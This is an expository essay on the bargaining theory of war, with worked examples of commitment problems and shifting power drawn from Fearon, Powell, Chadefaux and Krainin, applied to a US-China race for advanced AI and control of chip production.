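# Commitment problems and shifting power as causes of conflict over advanced AI

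## Why rivals who know the facts might still fight

A commitment problem occurs when a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because at least one side would later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars between states. It belongs to bargaining theory, which treats a dispute as a negotiation in which either side can stop negotiating and try to take what it wants by force, at some loss to itself. Scholars have since applied much the same reasoning to civil wars, coups and party politics.

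Advanced AI gives the theory a new application. Leading AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and some also aim for superintelligence, which would far exceed people. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe the United States and China as already racing for AGI, and ask whether it will break the nuclear deterrence that has kept superpowers out of war with each other for seventy years. James Fearon, the political scientist who gave the bargaining theory of war its standard form, contributed to a RAND volume on the same race, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

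A state that expects a rival's AI to leave it much weaker may have reason to attack, sabotage or race while it still can. Bargaining theory gives grounds for doubting that better intelligence, inspections or frank talk could always prevent such a conflict. Some conflicts happen because the sides lack information about each other, but others could happen between rivals who know all the relevant facts and reason about them correctly.

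### The puzzle

War is destructive, and both sides know this beforehand. Whatever settlement they reach, both would have been better off reaching it without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war, and later scholars call it the inefficiency puzzle. It applies even to a side that expects to gain from fighting, since that side would gain more by getting the same terms without a war.

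Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and the fighting costs each side 0.1. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it accepts any share above 0.5. B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it will concede up to 0.7. Both sides prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting, and these divisions form the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs the sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, here 0.2, which the sides save by not fighting. If A becomes stronger and the costs stay the same, the range shifts but keeps the same width. At *p* = 0.8, it runs from 0.7 to 0.9.

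The costs in this formula are relative to how much each side values the prize. A government that cares intensely about the outcome may therefore have a small *c* even if the war would kill many of its people. A small *c* narrows the range, but any positive cost leaves some of it.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions, none of which he considers especially strong. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each would take half the prize for certain at least as readily as an even chance of all or nothing. If they dislike risk, the range of settlements both prefer to fighting is even wider. The third is that the sides can divide the prize at any point.

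On this view, some familiar explanations of war are incomplete. Many scholars point to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could punish an attacker. Fearon accepts that anarchy leaves states free to fight, but that freedom does not give them a reason to choose something costly. Others hold that states fight when each expects to gain more from war than it will lose. In the example, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3, so both expect a net gain. But that does not explain why they would turn down a peaceful split that gives them 0.6 and 0.4.

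### Three ways to miss the deal

Fearon considers three reasons why sides that calculate well might still fail to settle: private information, commitment problems and indivisibility.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to misstate. Suppose A does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3, and puts a probability of 0.75 on the higher figure. A can demand 0.7 of the prize, which B will accept in either case. Or it can demand 0.9, which B will just accept if its costs are 0.3 but will fight over if they are 0.1. War is worth 0.5 to A, so the larger demand brings it an average of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.7 from the smaller one. If A wants the highest average payoff, it will therefore demand 0.9 and run a one-in-four risk of a war it does not want. If A had known B's costs, it would have demanded 0.7 when they were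 0.1 and 0.9 when they were 0.3, and B would have agreed.

A has no reason to believe B when it claims that its costs of fighting are low, because B would gain by making that claim even if its costs were high. Fearon proves for a model of this kind that an announcement B loses nothing by making changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. He finds the same difficulty in July 1914, when Russian officials warned that Russia would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. German leaders discounted the warnings because they knew that Russia had a motive for issuing them whether or not it meant to fight.

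Sides can also disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at 0.6 while B puts its own at 0.7, A wants at least 0.5 and B wants at least 0.6, and no division satisfies both. The sides could share what they know, but they may have reasons not to. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew far better than Russia how the Japanese army would perform. But the Russians would not have believed mere assurances, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

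A commitment problem can arise even when neither side has secrets and both can identify a division within the bargaining range. In the simple example, a deal that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 enforces itself, because A expects only 0.5 from fighting and B only 0.3. The problem arises when something will change what a side could get by fighting, or when the deal requires a side to do something later that it will by then have no reason to do. A treaty that both sides would sign if a court enforced it is worthless to them when they know that no court will.

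Indivisibility is the claim that no compromise exists because the thing in dispute cannot be split. Fearon's example is the quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. If the whole prize must go to one side, A's share is either 1 or 0, and neither lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much. States can usually add money or other issues to a bargain, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. The Spanish throne could in principle have changed hands every three years, and Fearon thinks convention and domestic politics were what prevented such an arrangement.

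### What it means to know everything

Complete information means that every side knows the others' capabilities, aims and the losses they would suffer in a war, and knows that the others know them too. The sides may still be unable to foresee how a war would end. In the example, both sides know that A has a 60 percent chance of winning, but not whether it would win.

The sides must, however, agree on the odds. Fearon adopts the game theorist John Harsanyi's strict standard of rationality, under which two agents with the same information about an uncertain event hold the same beliefs about it. By that standard, if two general staffs read the same files and reach different forecasts, at least one has made an error, perhaps because the problem was too complex, and a strictly rationalist explanation leaves such errors out. This considerable idealisation is probably least realistic for an unfamiliar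 technology, since two teams of engineers could study identical test results and still disagree about what the next AI system will be able to do. A conflict that arose from their disagreement would be a case of misperception, even though nobody had hidden anything.

Rivals can know each other's aims and still be unable to rely on each other's promises. In Fearon's account of commitment problems, the sides understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, but each side can see that the other will have good reason to break its word.

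In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell separated informational explanations of conflict from commitment explanations by asking whether the sides would still fight if they had complete information. The problem is purely informational if they would not, and purely one of commitment if they would.

Real cases mix the two, and applying the test to them requires a counterfactual judgement. Powell's main example is the approach of the Second World War in Europe. Through the 1930s British leaders were very unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions partly in the hope of finding a point at which he would be satisfied. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they grew steadily more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede, and this knowledge brought war closer. The standard informational models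 cannot produce this sequence, because in them a side that knows the least its rival will accept always prefers to concede it. (In the example above, A will accept no less than 0.5, which is what it expects from war. Conceding that leaves B with 0.5, more than the 0.3 it expects from war, and B would also gain by conceding A's minimum at any other value of *p*.) Powell admits that Hitler remained unsure whether Britain would fight, and that this may have determined when the war began. He thinks it much less likely that this uncertainty determined whether there would be a war at all.

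Long civil wars also suggest that rivals who know the facts might still fight. Powell's later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, cites Fearon's finding that a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more and a tenth last more than twenty-five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do and how much it will bear, so it is hard to see how private information could explain another twenty years of war. This evidence is only suggestive, since theorists have built models in which private information does produce long delays in reaching agreement. Powell himself describes the turn towards commitment problems as a research "bet".

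### Why an indivisible prize is a problem of promises

Fearon explains war by private information, commitment problems, or indivisible stakes. When rivals know all the facts, private information can no longer explain why they fight, but commitment problems still can. Indivisibility also appears to remain an explanation, since knowing all the facts about a throne does not make it any easier to divide. Powell argues that it remains one only because it is really a commitment problem.

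His argument begins by treating war over an indivisible prize as a lottery in which both sides also lose something by fighting. Suppose the prize is worth 1, A wins it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. If they instead held a lottery with the same odds and no fighting, A's expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and B's from 0.3 to 0.4. Both would prefer this lottery, and it wouldn't require them to divide the prize. The same reasoning applies to any fight over an indivisible prize, however complicated, because the fight gives each side some chance of winning and destroys something along the way. Both sides would do better with a lottery that offers the same chances and destroys nothing. Complete information matters here because it ensures that the two sides agree on the chances.

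A deal exists, but the sides do not make it because whoever lost the draw would fight rather than accept the result. If B lost, it would have nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.3 to it, so it would fight. A would do the same if it lost, since a war would be worth 0.5 to it. Both sides can work this out in advance, which makes the draw pointless. Powell compares them to two firms in a contract dispute that would both rather go to arbitration than pay for a trial. Arbitration helps them only if it is binding, meaning that the loser cannot still go to court.

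Indivisibility still matters. When A and B can split the prize 0.6 to 0.4, each prefers its share to war, so the bargain needs no enforcement. When they cannot split it, every peaceful outcome leaves one side with nothing, and that side will want to fight. Indivisibility therefore rules out self-enforcing bargains and leaves only those that need an enforcer. Scholars who study disputes over holy places or homelands may well be right that such disputes are unusually hard to settle, but on Powell's argument this is because the parties have no way to hold the loser to the result.

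Sometimes a dispute looks indivisible only because one side fears what the other would do after a compromise. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. Territory is among the most divisible things states fight over, and the islands themselves would have been a small loss. Fearon thinks the Finns were reluctant largely because they believed Stalin would use his improved position to press for more, and he had no way to commit himself not to. Private information also complicated the bargaining, so the commitment problem was not the only obstacle.

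### A lead that only one side can hold

A similar claim of indivisibility is common in discussions of AI. According to this argument, if AGI confers a decisive strategic advantage, the first to build it gets everything and there is nothing to negotiate about. Such an advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its preferred outcomes on rivals and to keep doing so. The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026) presents the AGI race as a winner-takes-all contest and concludes that the mutual deterrence of the Cold War cannot stabilize it.

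Two sides cannot each be decisively ahead of the other, so the lead itself cannot be shared. But they want the lead mostly for wealth, security and a say in how the world runs, which they could share in any proportion. Suppose the total benefits are worth 1, A would win the race with probability 0.6, and racing leaves each side 0.1 worse off through spending, haste and danger. The race is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. If B instead let A build the technology alone in return for 0.4 of the benefits, both would gain 0.1 compared with racing.

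The problem is that B has to stand down first, while it still has a chance of winning, and A hands over the 0.4 afterwards, when B has no chance. A side with a decisive strategic advantage can by definition impose the outcome it prefers, and if A cares only about its own share, it would prefer to keep the 0.4. Drawing lots for the right to build does not help either. The loser still has its laboratories and its odds in the race, so it has a strong reason to keep building, perhaps in secret. If it did stop, it would depend on the winner's generosity from then on.

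"Winner takes all" thus mainly describes an enforcement problem, since nobody could make the winner share. If no compromise over the prize were possible, each side could only try to win it or wreck the other's attempt. But if a deal fails because the winner cannot commit to sharing, then anything that could hold it to that commitment, or keep the loser strong enough to insist on its share, would reduce the reason to race.

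The premise is also open to dispute. According to the summary of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Sam Winter-Levy on nuclear deterrence, a bid for dominance through AI is a massive and unlikely gamble, and people tend to underrate the constraints on gaining a decisive strategic advantage. For instance, if the loser of the race kept a working nuclear deterrent, it would still have something to bargain with, and the winner would not take all.

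### From a label to a mechanism

Calling a conflict over AI a commitment problem does not by itself explain it. Powell warned in 2006 that the concept would explain little if the inability to commit led to conflict in a different way in every case. It would then be a "catch-all label" for the fact that states have no sovereign above them. His handbook chapter defines the term broadly, so that a commitment problem exists whenever every equilibrium of a game is worse for the players than some other outcome they could have reached together. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. The prisoner's dilemma meets this definition. Suppose two rivals get 3 each if both hold back from building a weapon and 1 each if both build it, while a side that builds alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both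 build and get 1 each instead of 3.

The payoff table shows that the rivals are stuck, but its numbers were assumed. An explanation must cover why a rival gains by breaking the deal, how much it gains, and what would remove that gain. The literature offers a few mechanisms specific enough to do this, and four of them can operate when both sides are fully informed.

A side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to leave its future strength unused, so its rival may prefer to fight now rather than accept the terms it will face later. If that growth comes from a choice to invest, in an AI programme for instance, peace may depend on whether the rising side can credibly agree not to invest. A first-strike advantage can also lead to war if attacking first improves the odds of winning so much that no division of the prize leaves both sides content to wait. Even when each side can deter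 the other, deterrence may require such heavy and prolonged spending on arms that a side may prefer a single war that would end it.

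## How an expected shift in power defeats a bargain

Powell worked out how far a declining side's prospects must worsen before it would rather fight now than wait. This threshold depends on how much the rising side can hand over at once and how much it will still have reason to give later.

In Powell's model, two sides divide benefits that keep arriving, such as the revenue from a territory. They can settle how to divide today's benefits, because one side hands the other its share, but neither can bind itself to a future division. Either side can instead use force, which gives it some chance of taking all the benefits from then on but destroys part of them. The odds of winning change over time, and both sides know how they will change.

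Suppose the benefits come to 1 unit per period. Both sides value later benefits slightly less than present ones, so a unit next period is worth 0.9 today, a unit the period after that 0.81, and so on. The 0.9 is called the discount factor and usually written *δ*. Lasting peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. War destroys a fifth of this, or 2, and the winner takes the remaining 8. The declining side would win a war today with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 4.8 to it and 3.2 to the rising side.

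Now suppose both sides expect the declining side's chance of winning to fall to 0.5 next period and stay there. Both would prefer some deals to war, such as an equal split in every period, which would give each side 5. But from next period on, the declining side could get only 4 by fighting. The rising side could then cut the declining side's share from 0.5 to 0.4 per period, which is worth exactly 4, and the declining side would gain nothing by refusing. Because the declining side expects this cut, it values the equal split at 0.5 today plus 0.9 × 4 for the rest, or 4.1 in all, which is less than the 4.8 it expects from war now.

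The rising side can improve its offer by giving up all of today's unit. That brings the total to 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, which is still 0.2 too little. The declining side attacks, and the two sides together lose 2 units in a war that another 0.2 today would have prevented.

### When the rising side makes all the offers

This version of the example rests on an assumption about how the sides bargain: the rising side always makes the offer, and the declining side can only accept it or fight. Powell analyses the same arrangement in his handbook chapter. Write *M*<sub>D</sub>(*t*) for what the declining side expects from fighting in period *t*, which is 4.8 today. If it waits, it gets today's payment and can still fight next period. The smallest payment that makes waiting worthwhile is therefore

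*M*<sub>D</sub>(*t*) − *δM*<sub>D</sub>(*t*+1).

The rising side will never pay more than this, because its rival would have accepted less. So in every period the declining side ends up with just what it could have got by fighting, and everything that peace saves goes to the rising side. That gives the rising side a strong reason to buy its rival off whenever it can. It fails only if the necessary payment is larger than all it has to give, and this is Powell's first condition for war:

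*M*<sub>D</sub>(*t*) − *δM*<sub>D</sub>(*t*+1) > today's benefit.

If *p*′ is the declining side's chance of winning next period, the condition in the running example becomes 4.8 − 7.2*p*′ > 1, which holds when *p*′ is below about 0.53. A drop of just over seven percentage points from 0.6 is enough to start the war.

Powell lets the size of the benefit vary randomly from period to period, as it might with the state of the economy. Fighting destroys the current period's benefit, so a small benefit does not make war less attractive, but it leaves the rising side with less to offer. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.55. It then needs to receive 0.84 in the current period to stay at peace. The rising side can offer that much in an ordinary period, but war breaks out in any period that yields less than 0.84. A larger expected fall increases the share of periods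 that yield too little to prevent war.

The declining side attacks because it correctly forecasts the shift in power. Neither side has hidden anything or made a mistake. If the declining side had wrongly expected its chance of winning to stay at 0.6, it would have accepted 0.48 today and discovered its weakness only when it was too late to gain from fighting. Better intelligence about a coming shift can therefore make this kind of war more likely.

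### A condition that holds however the sides bargain

The rising side may not always be able to dictate terms. The declining side might make the offers next period, or a mediator might persuade both sides to share the gains from peace. The declining side would then expect to get more later than it could by fighting later, so it would need less today to accept a bargain.

Powell's second condition allows for this by asking for the most that the declining side could get under any procedure at all. Today it could receive the whole benefit. From next period on it could receive everything except what the rising side could secure by fighting, since the rising side would never settle for less than that. With *B* for the value of lasting peace (10 in the example) and *M*<sub>R</sub> for the rising side's value of fighting, the best credible offer is worth

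1 + *δ*[*B* − *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*+1)].

If *M*<sub>D</sub>(*t*) is greater than this, no way of bargaining can prevent a war. Powell rearranges the inequality to give

*δM*<sub>R</sub>(*t*+1) − *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>D</sub>(*t*)].

The left side of the inequality measures how much the rising party's prospects in a war improve from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the total available to divide minus what the two parties together could expect from fighting. War is certain when the shift is larger than the surplus.

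In the example, the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2. If the declining side's chance of winning drops from 0.6 to 0.2, fighting next period will be worth 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 to the rising side, or 5.76 after discounting. That is 2.56 more than the 3.2 it could get by fighting today, so the shift exceeds the surplus and war follows. If the chance drops only to 0.4, the shift is 1.12, which is less than the surplus, so the condition fails. The condition holds only if the chance drops below about 0.28.

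The two thresholds, 0.53 and 0.28, are far apart because they rest on opposite assumptions about who will get the surplus after the shift. Avoiding war next period will again save 2 units, worth 1.8 today. In the first case the rising side keeps all of that surplus, and in the second the declining side does. The table shows the payment the declining side needs today under each assumption. Only 1 unit is available, so a required payment above 1 means war.

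| Declining side's chance of winning next period | Payment needed today if the rising side captures the later surplus | Payment needed today if the declining side captures it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.48 | none |
| 0.55 | 0.84 | none |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | none |
| 0.40 | 1.92 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 2.64 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 3.00 | 1.20 |

Between 0.28 and 0.53, whether the declining side attacks also depends on how it expects the later surplus to be divided. If both sides expected to share it equally, for example, the threshold would be about 0.40. A custom or institution that reliably gave the weaker party a good part of the gains from peace would prevent some wars, even if it could not stop the stronger party from using its strength to bargain. It would not prevent war below 0.28, because the declining side would attack even if it expected to capture the whole surplus.

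In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) established the general condition for a large class of games, including ones in which the odds change partly by chance. If every peaceful course of events includes a moment when one side's prospects are expected to shift by more than the surplus, the game has no equilibrium without costly conflict.

His later article applies the condition to a simple case of preventive war, in which the declining side makes all the offers and power shifts only once, after the first period. If both sides are patient enough, the declining side is sure to fight when the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of benefits that survives a war, exceeds the fraction that the war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the fall must exceed 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25 percentage points. The less patient sides in the running example need a fall of about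 32 points, because they put more weight on the unit that the declining side can collect today.

Powell acknowledges that this condition may look suspect because it requires a shift in power larger than the whole bargaining surplus. A side can often limit its loss of power. For example, a government that loses revenue can spend a larger share of what remains on its army, so a large economic shock need not cause a large military one. Powell leaves the sources of sudden shifts to further research, though he points out that a third party could easily cause one by changing sides.

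### Whether fighting settles anything

Both conditions assume that war ends the problem. In Powell's models, the winner eliminates the loser and takes everything that survives, so a declining side that fights now locks in its current odds of winning. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) object in *The Armed Peace* that this explanation is incomplete because it does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. They instead model war as a sequence of battles, with opportunities to negotiate a settlement throughout.

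The objection matters most where the loser of a war could recover. Suppose again that the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.5, but that victory is worth *v* instead of 8 because the beaten rival may one day return to the contest. Fighting now is worth 0.6*v*, while the best offer, all of today's unit, is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5*v*. The declining side fights only if *v* is greater than about 6.7. Below that value, the offer is enough to prevent war, even though the odds are shifting as before. A more destructive war, such as a nuclear one, also lowers *v*. Applying Powell's conditions to a real rivalry therefore requires asking what an attack would achieve and for how long, as well as how fast power is shifting.

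### What the rising side can hand over now

If the rising side could give the other side enough immediately, its inability to make binding promises would not prevent a bargain. The limit on what it can give immediately is therefore as important to the mechanism as the shift in power. Powell found the same limit in several models that other scholars had built to explain conflicts within states.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for instance, modelled a country in which a poor majority and a rich elite compete for control of the government. When the poor are in power and the economy slumps, the rich have less to lose from a coup and may attempt one. The government would like to buy them off with low taxes, but it cannot set a tax rate below zero, so one period of low taxes may not be enough and it would have to promise several. The economy will probably recover in the next period, though,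 and once the threat of a coup is gone, the poor will have reason to raise taxes again. The rich foresee this and stage the coup during the slump. Under some conditions the country alternates between democracy and authoritarian rule, because the rich also give up power when they face revolution in hard times.

Fearon's model of separatist civil war has a similar structure. The government is usually strong, and the rebels then have to accept its terms. Occasionally it is weak, and they can fight. The most it can concede while it is weak is complete control of the region until it recovers. The rebels know that it will probably recover soon and take back what it gave. Temporary control is therefore typically worth less to them than a war that might win permanent secession, so they rebel while the government is weak.

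In both models the side that attacks is weak most of the time. It is declining only in the sense that its present advantage is about to disappear. Powell also finds this pattern in ordinary party politics, where the conflict is administrative. A party that seldom wins office may use a rare term in power to entrench its policy, perhaps by setting up an agency whose procedures can be challenged in court. Entrenchment has a drawback for the party, because it makes the policy harder to adapt to new circumstances. The party may accept this because the dominant party would probably overturn an unprotected policy, and a party that is hardly ever in office has few chances to retaliate.

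The rising side can sometimes find more to offer. Powell observes that anything that increases what it can commit to giving eases the problem, and mentions access to capital markets and outside assistance such as foreign aid. In the example in which the chance falls to 0.5, the rising side needs 1.2 today and has only 1. If it borrows the missing 0.2, the declining side accepts and there is no war. The rising side then keeps 0.6 per period from then on, worth 5.4 today. After repaying the 0.2, it has 5.2, compared with the 3.2 it could expect from war.

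Borrowing works only if the lender expects to be repaid. The rising side then makes its promise to the lender instead of to its rival, which helps if the lender can enforce repayment in a way the rival cannot, such as by refusing further credit. A gift from a third party doesn't have to be repaid, and an outsider that would lose more than 0.2 from the war would be better off paying the sum. Handing over a lasting asset, such as land, may help less than expected, because a side that has grown stronger can demand it back.

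A slower shift can also prevent war. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning still falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but passes through 0.55 on the way. The rising side now has to concede 0.84 in the first period and 0.80 in the second. Each period's benefits are enough to cover the concession, so the peace holds, even though power shifts as far in total as in the case that led to war. The slower shift lets the rising side draw on a second period's benefits to compensate the declining side.

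Whether a shift is slow enough for a bargain depends on how much the rising side can concede before the odds change. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, so that lasting peace is worth 100 and victory in war 80. One period's benefit is then only a hundredth of what is at stake. If the rising side makes all the offers, the declining side will fight when it expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.6 to below about 0.593 next period, a drop of less than one percentage point. A shift that is small by historical standards may therefore be too fast to offset with concessions if it happens almost overnight.

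### Slow shifts that go on for a long time

Slowing the shift does not always prevent war. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, studies a model with complete information in which power can keep shifting for any number of periods. He derives a sufficient condition for war that covers more cases than earlier ones did. It implies that relatively slow shifts can cause a preventive war if they persist, and that a shift can lead to war after a delay. He presents these results as a link between the bargaining models and power transition theory, an older school that attributes major wars to long-run changes in the relative strength of states.

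Extending Powell's calculation further into the future shows why slow shifts in power can be dangerous. His general condition extends only one period ahead and assumes that the rising side will then settle for whatever it could get by fighting at that point. But if its strength is still growing, it can do better by waiting to fight until its odds have improved again. The rising side may therefore hold out for more next period than Powell's calculation allows, which leaves less for its rival.

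Over *n* periods, the most the declining side could receive is the entire benefit of each of those periods and, after that, everything except what the rising side could then secure by fighting. War is certain if even this is not enough, that is, if for some number of periods *n*

*M*<sub>D</sub>(*t*) + *δ*<sup>*n*</sup>*M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*+*n*) > *B*.

When *n* is 1, this condition is Powell's in another form. With larger values of *n*, it also covers wars that can't be found by examining a single step.

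If the discount factor is again 0.9 and the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.60 to 0.43, 0.26 and then 0.10, no single step is big enough to satisfy the one-period condition. After three periods, however, fighting will be worth 7.2 to the rising side, or 5.25 in today's terms. The declining side could get 4.8 by fighting now, so the two claims total 10.05, slightly more than the 10 available. No peaceful arrangement can satisfy both sides, and they know this before the first step occurs.

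More patient rivals can go to war over much slower shifts in power. With a discount factor of 0.99, the one-period condition requires a drop of about 26 percentage points, but a drop of two points per period also makes war certain if it continues for twenty periods.

This result concerns the general condition, which assumes that future bargaining goes as well as possible for the declining side. If the rising side makes all the offers, looking one step ahead is enough to tell whether bargaining fails, because the declining side never expects more than the value of fighting. Under Powell's first condition, the sequence from 0.60 to 0.10 would lead to war at the first step. Looking further ahead adds cases of war that fairer bargaining might have seemed able to prevent.

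The delay that Krainin describes can arise when a large shift is still some way off. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning will stay at 0.6 next period and drop to 0.2 in the period after that. War is certain by next period, since the general condition will then hold, but neither side wants to start it today. If they wait, they can divide today's unit and still fight next period on the same odds. Together, they value this at 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, compared with 8 if they fight now. Any division that gives the declining side between 0.48 and 0.68 of today's unit leaves both better off than fighting at once. They therefore make a deal today and go to war next period, although neither has learned anything in the meantime. An observer who saw only the first period might think the two sides had reached a lasting agreement about the shift.

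## Whether the rising side could agree not to rise

In Powell's models, the two sides cannot control how power shifts and can only decide how to respond. That assumption suits a rivalry in which one country's population grows faster than the other's. It suits AI less well, because AI capability grows when companies and governments decide to buy chips, build data centres and hire researchers. Scholars call a power shift endogenous when it results from a side's own decision to invest. If the rising side gains power by choosing to invest, it could perhaps agree not to do so.

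The rising side would have good reason to agree not to rise. In the running example, war leaves it with 3.2, while a peace in which power never shifted could give it as much as 5.2. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state facing a preventive attack would not give up some of its future strength, and concludes that if war breaks out, something must have made that bargain impossible or not worth making.

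### Giving up strength instead of promising to share

In Chadefaux's model, two fully informed sides bargain twice. Each time they divide a territory, which they value for itself, and they separately divide a stock of military resources, which they value only as a means of winning. The division of resources in the first round sets each side's chance of winning a war in the second. That chance changes smoothly with the side's share of the resources, from zero if it has none to certainty if it has them all. Under these assumptions the sides never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

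Suppose the declining side's chance of winning is due to fall from 0.6 to 0.2, far enough to make war certain however the sides bargain over benefits. If the rising side scraps or hands over enough capability to hold that chance at 0.6, its rival will accept 0.48 per period, and the rising side keeps 0.52, worth 5.2 in all. The rising side could instead rise a little, letting the chance fall to 0.55, give its rival 0.84 in the first period, and still end up with 5.2. No peaceful route gives it more than 5.2 of the total 10, because the declining side can always get 4.8 by fighting today.

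Scrapping a battleship changes what a navy can do next year, which a promise to share future benefits does not. Chadefaux's examples of such restraint include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited five navies, among them the fast-growing American one, and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited his fleet to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the record shows, because a government that expects its build-up to cause a war may quietly decide against it.

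These cases show that states do bargain over power. They are weaker evidence that such bargains prevent wars, because nobody knows whether Britain and the United States would have fought without the treaty.

The theorem also leaves out third states, and a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour weakens itself against the others. Chadefaux sketches a model with three states in which the middle state, B, must make concessions to a declining neighbour, C, that will weaken it against its other neighbour, A. If B would then lose enough to A, it fights C instead, even though all three states are fully informed and can negotiate over the sources of power. A limit on AI that satisfied Washington and Beijing could still fail because one of them feared a third country.

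### When the thing conceded is itself a source of power

Chadefaux's first model separates benefits from power, so the rising side can give up cannons without giving up anything it enjoys. Often the same object provides both, as when land yields income and supports an army. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) studies this case. In its model, two states divide territory in each period, and the division determines their odds of winning a war in the next. One state proposes each division, and the other accepts it or fights a war that eliminates one of them.

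Fearon shows that the second state will concede rather than fight, even though the first concession makes the next demand harder to resist. This holds provided that neither state likes gambling for its own sake, that they can divide the territory as finely as they wish, and that small changes in territory produce only small changes in the odds of winning a war. The proposer can then always find a demand just small enough for the other state to prefer conceding to fighting.

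Suppose the second state starts with half the territory, each state's chance of winning a war equals its share, and the discount factor *δ* is 0.9. Suppose also that a war would inflict a one-time loss *c* of 1 on the second state, as much as the whole territory yields in a period. The proposer can then take another *c*(1 − *δ*)² = 0.01 of the territory every period. If territory did not affect power, the second state would concede *c*(1 − *δ*) = 0.1 at once and nothing more. The prospect of further demands makes it concede less at a time, but this only slows its losses. It has given up the same 0.1 after ten periods and its entire half after about fifty.

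Whether the concessions stop depends on how strongly territory affects each state's odds of winning a war. If the effect is weak, they stop at a stable division that depends little on how much each state held at the start. If it is strong, even a modest initial advantage grows until the smaller state has lost everything or nearly everything. Fearon counts this outcome as efficient because no war is fought, though it may be bad for the state that disappears. A lead in AI could grow in the same way if capability brings in revenue and the revenue buys more capability.

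Gradual concession fails when a small transfer causes a large jump in power. Fearon's example is a river halfway between two capitals. Each state holds its own bank, and a state that lets the other across can no longer defend itself. Suppose side 1 would win a war today with probability 0.7. With the values of the running example, fighting is then worth 5.6 to it, more than the 5 it gets from holding half the land for ever, so it wants more. If the border moved slightly and side 1 kept a promise to stop there, both sides would do better than by fighting. But once across the river, side 1 would be certain to win any war and would demand the rest. Side 2 would get about 0.5 from the current period and nothing afterwards, while it can expect 2.4 from fighting now. It therefore refuses the concession, and side 1 attacks.

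How large a jump must be to cause war depends on how one models the losses from war. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can lead to war between patient states, because he treats war as a one-time loss that becomes trivial beside an endless stream of benefits. Powell reworked the model so that war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits. If that fraction is a fifth, a jump must reach at least 25 percentage points to ensure war between patient states, the same threshold he found for shifts that nobody chose. Small jumps are probably common, since the rivers and mountain ranges that can produce them are common. Powell considers jumps this large less plausible.

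Fearon's peaceful result assumes that both states have the same discount factor. Chadefaux found that if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does, and the odds of winning a war respond steeply to territory, the sides may fight even though power never shifts suddenly. The declining side wants a large concession now to protect its later position, and an impatient rising side will not give up that much. Chadefaux suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy might be the most dangerous pairing, but he warns that a government's patience is hard to measure.

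### Chips and the factories that make them

Companies train and run advanced AI systems on large numbers of specialised chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of the most advanced ones. Since 2022 the United States government has restricted which of these chips may go to China. The chips earn money for whoever uses them and add to later AI capability, so a bargain over chips resembles Fearon's bargain over land more than a bargain over battleships.

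Two governments could in principle agree on how many chips each side buys in a year, and each shipment would shift the balance of power only slightly. Fearon's result suggests that in this case the sides would bargain and make concessions without fighting. Control of the chip factories, however, could change all at once. If China took control of Taiwan and the factories kept running, the balance of supply would shift suddenly, though the factories might not keep running, since they depend on foreign equipment and skilled staff. The two sides could still divide the output, but whoever held the factories could later change the shares, so the other side would again be relying on a promise.

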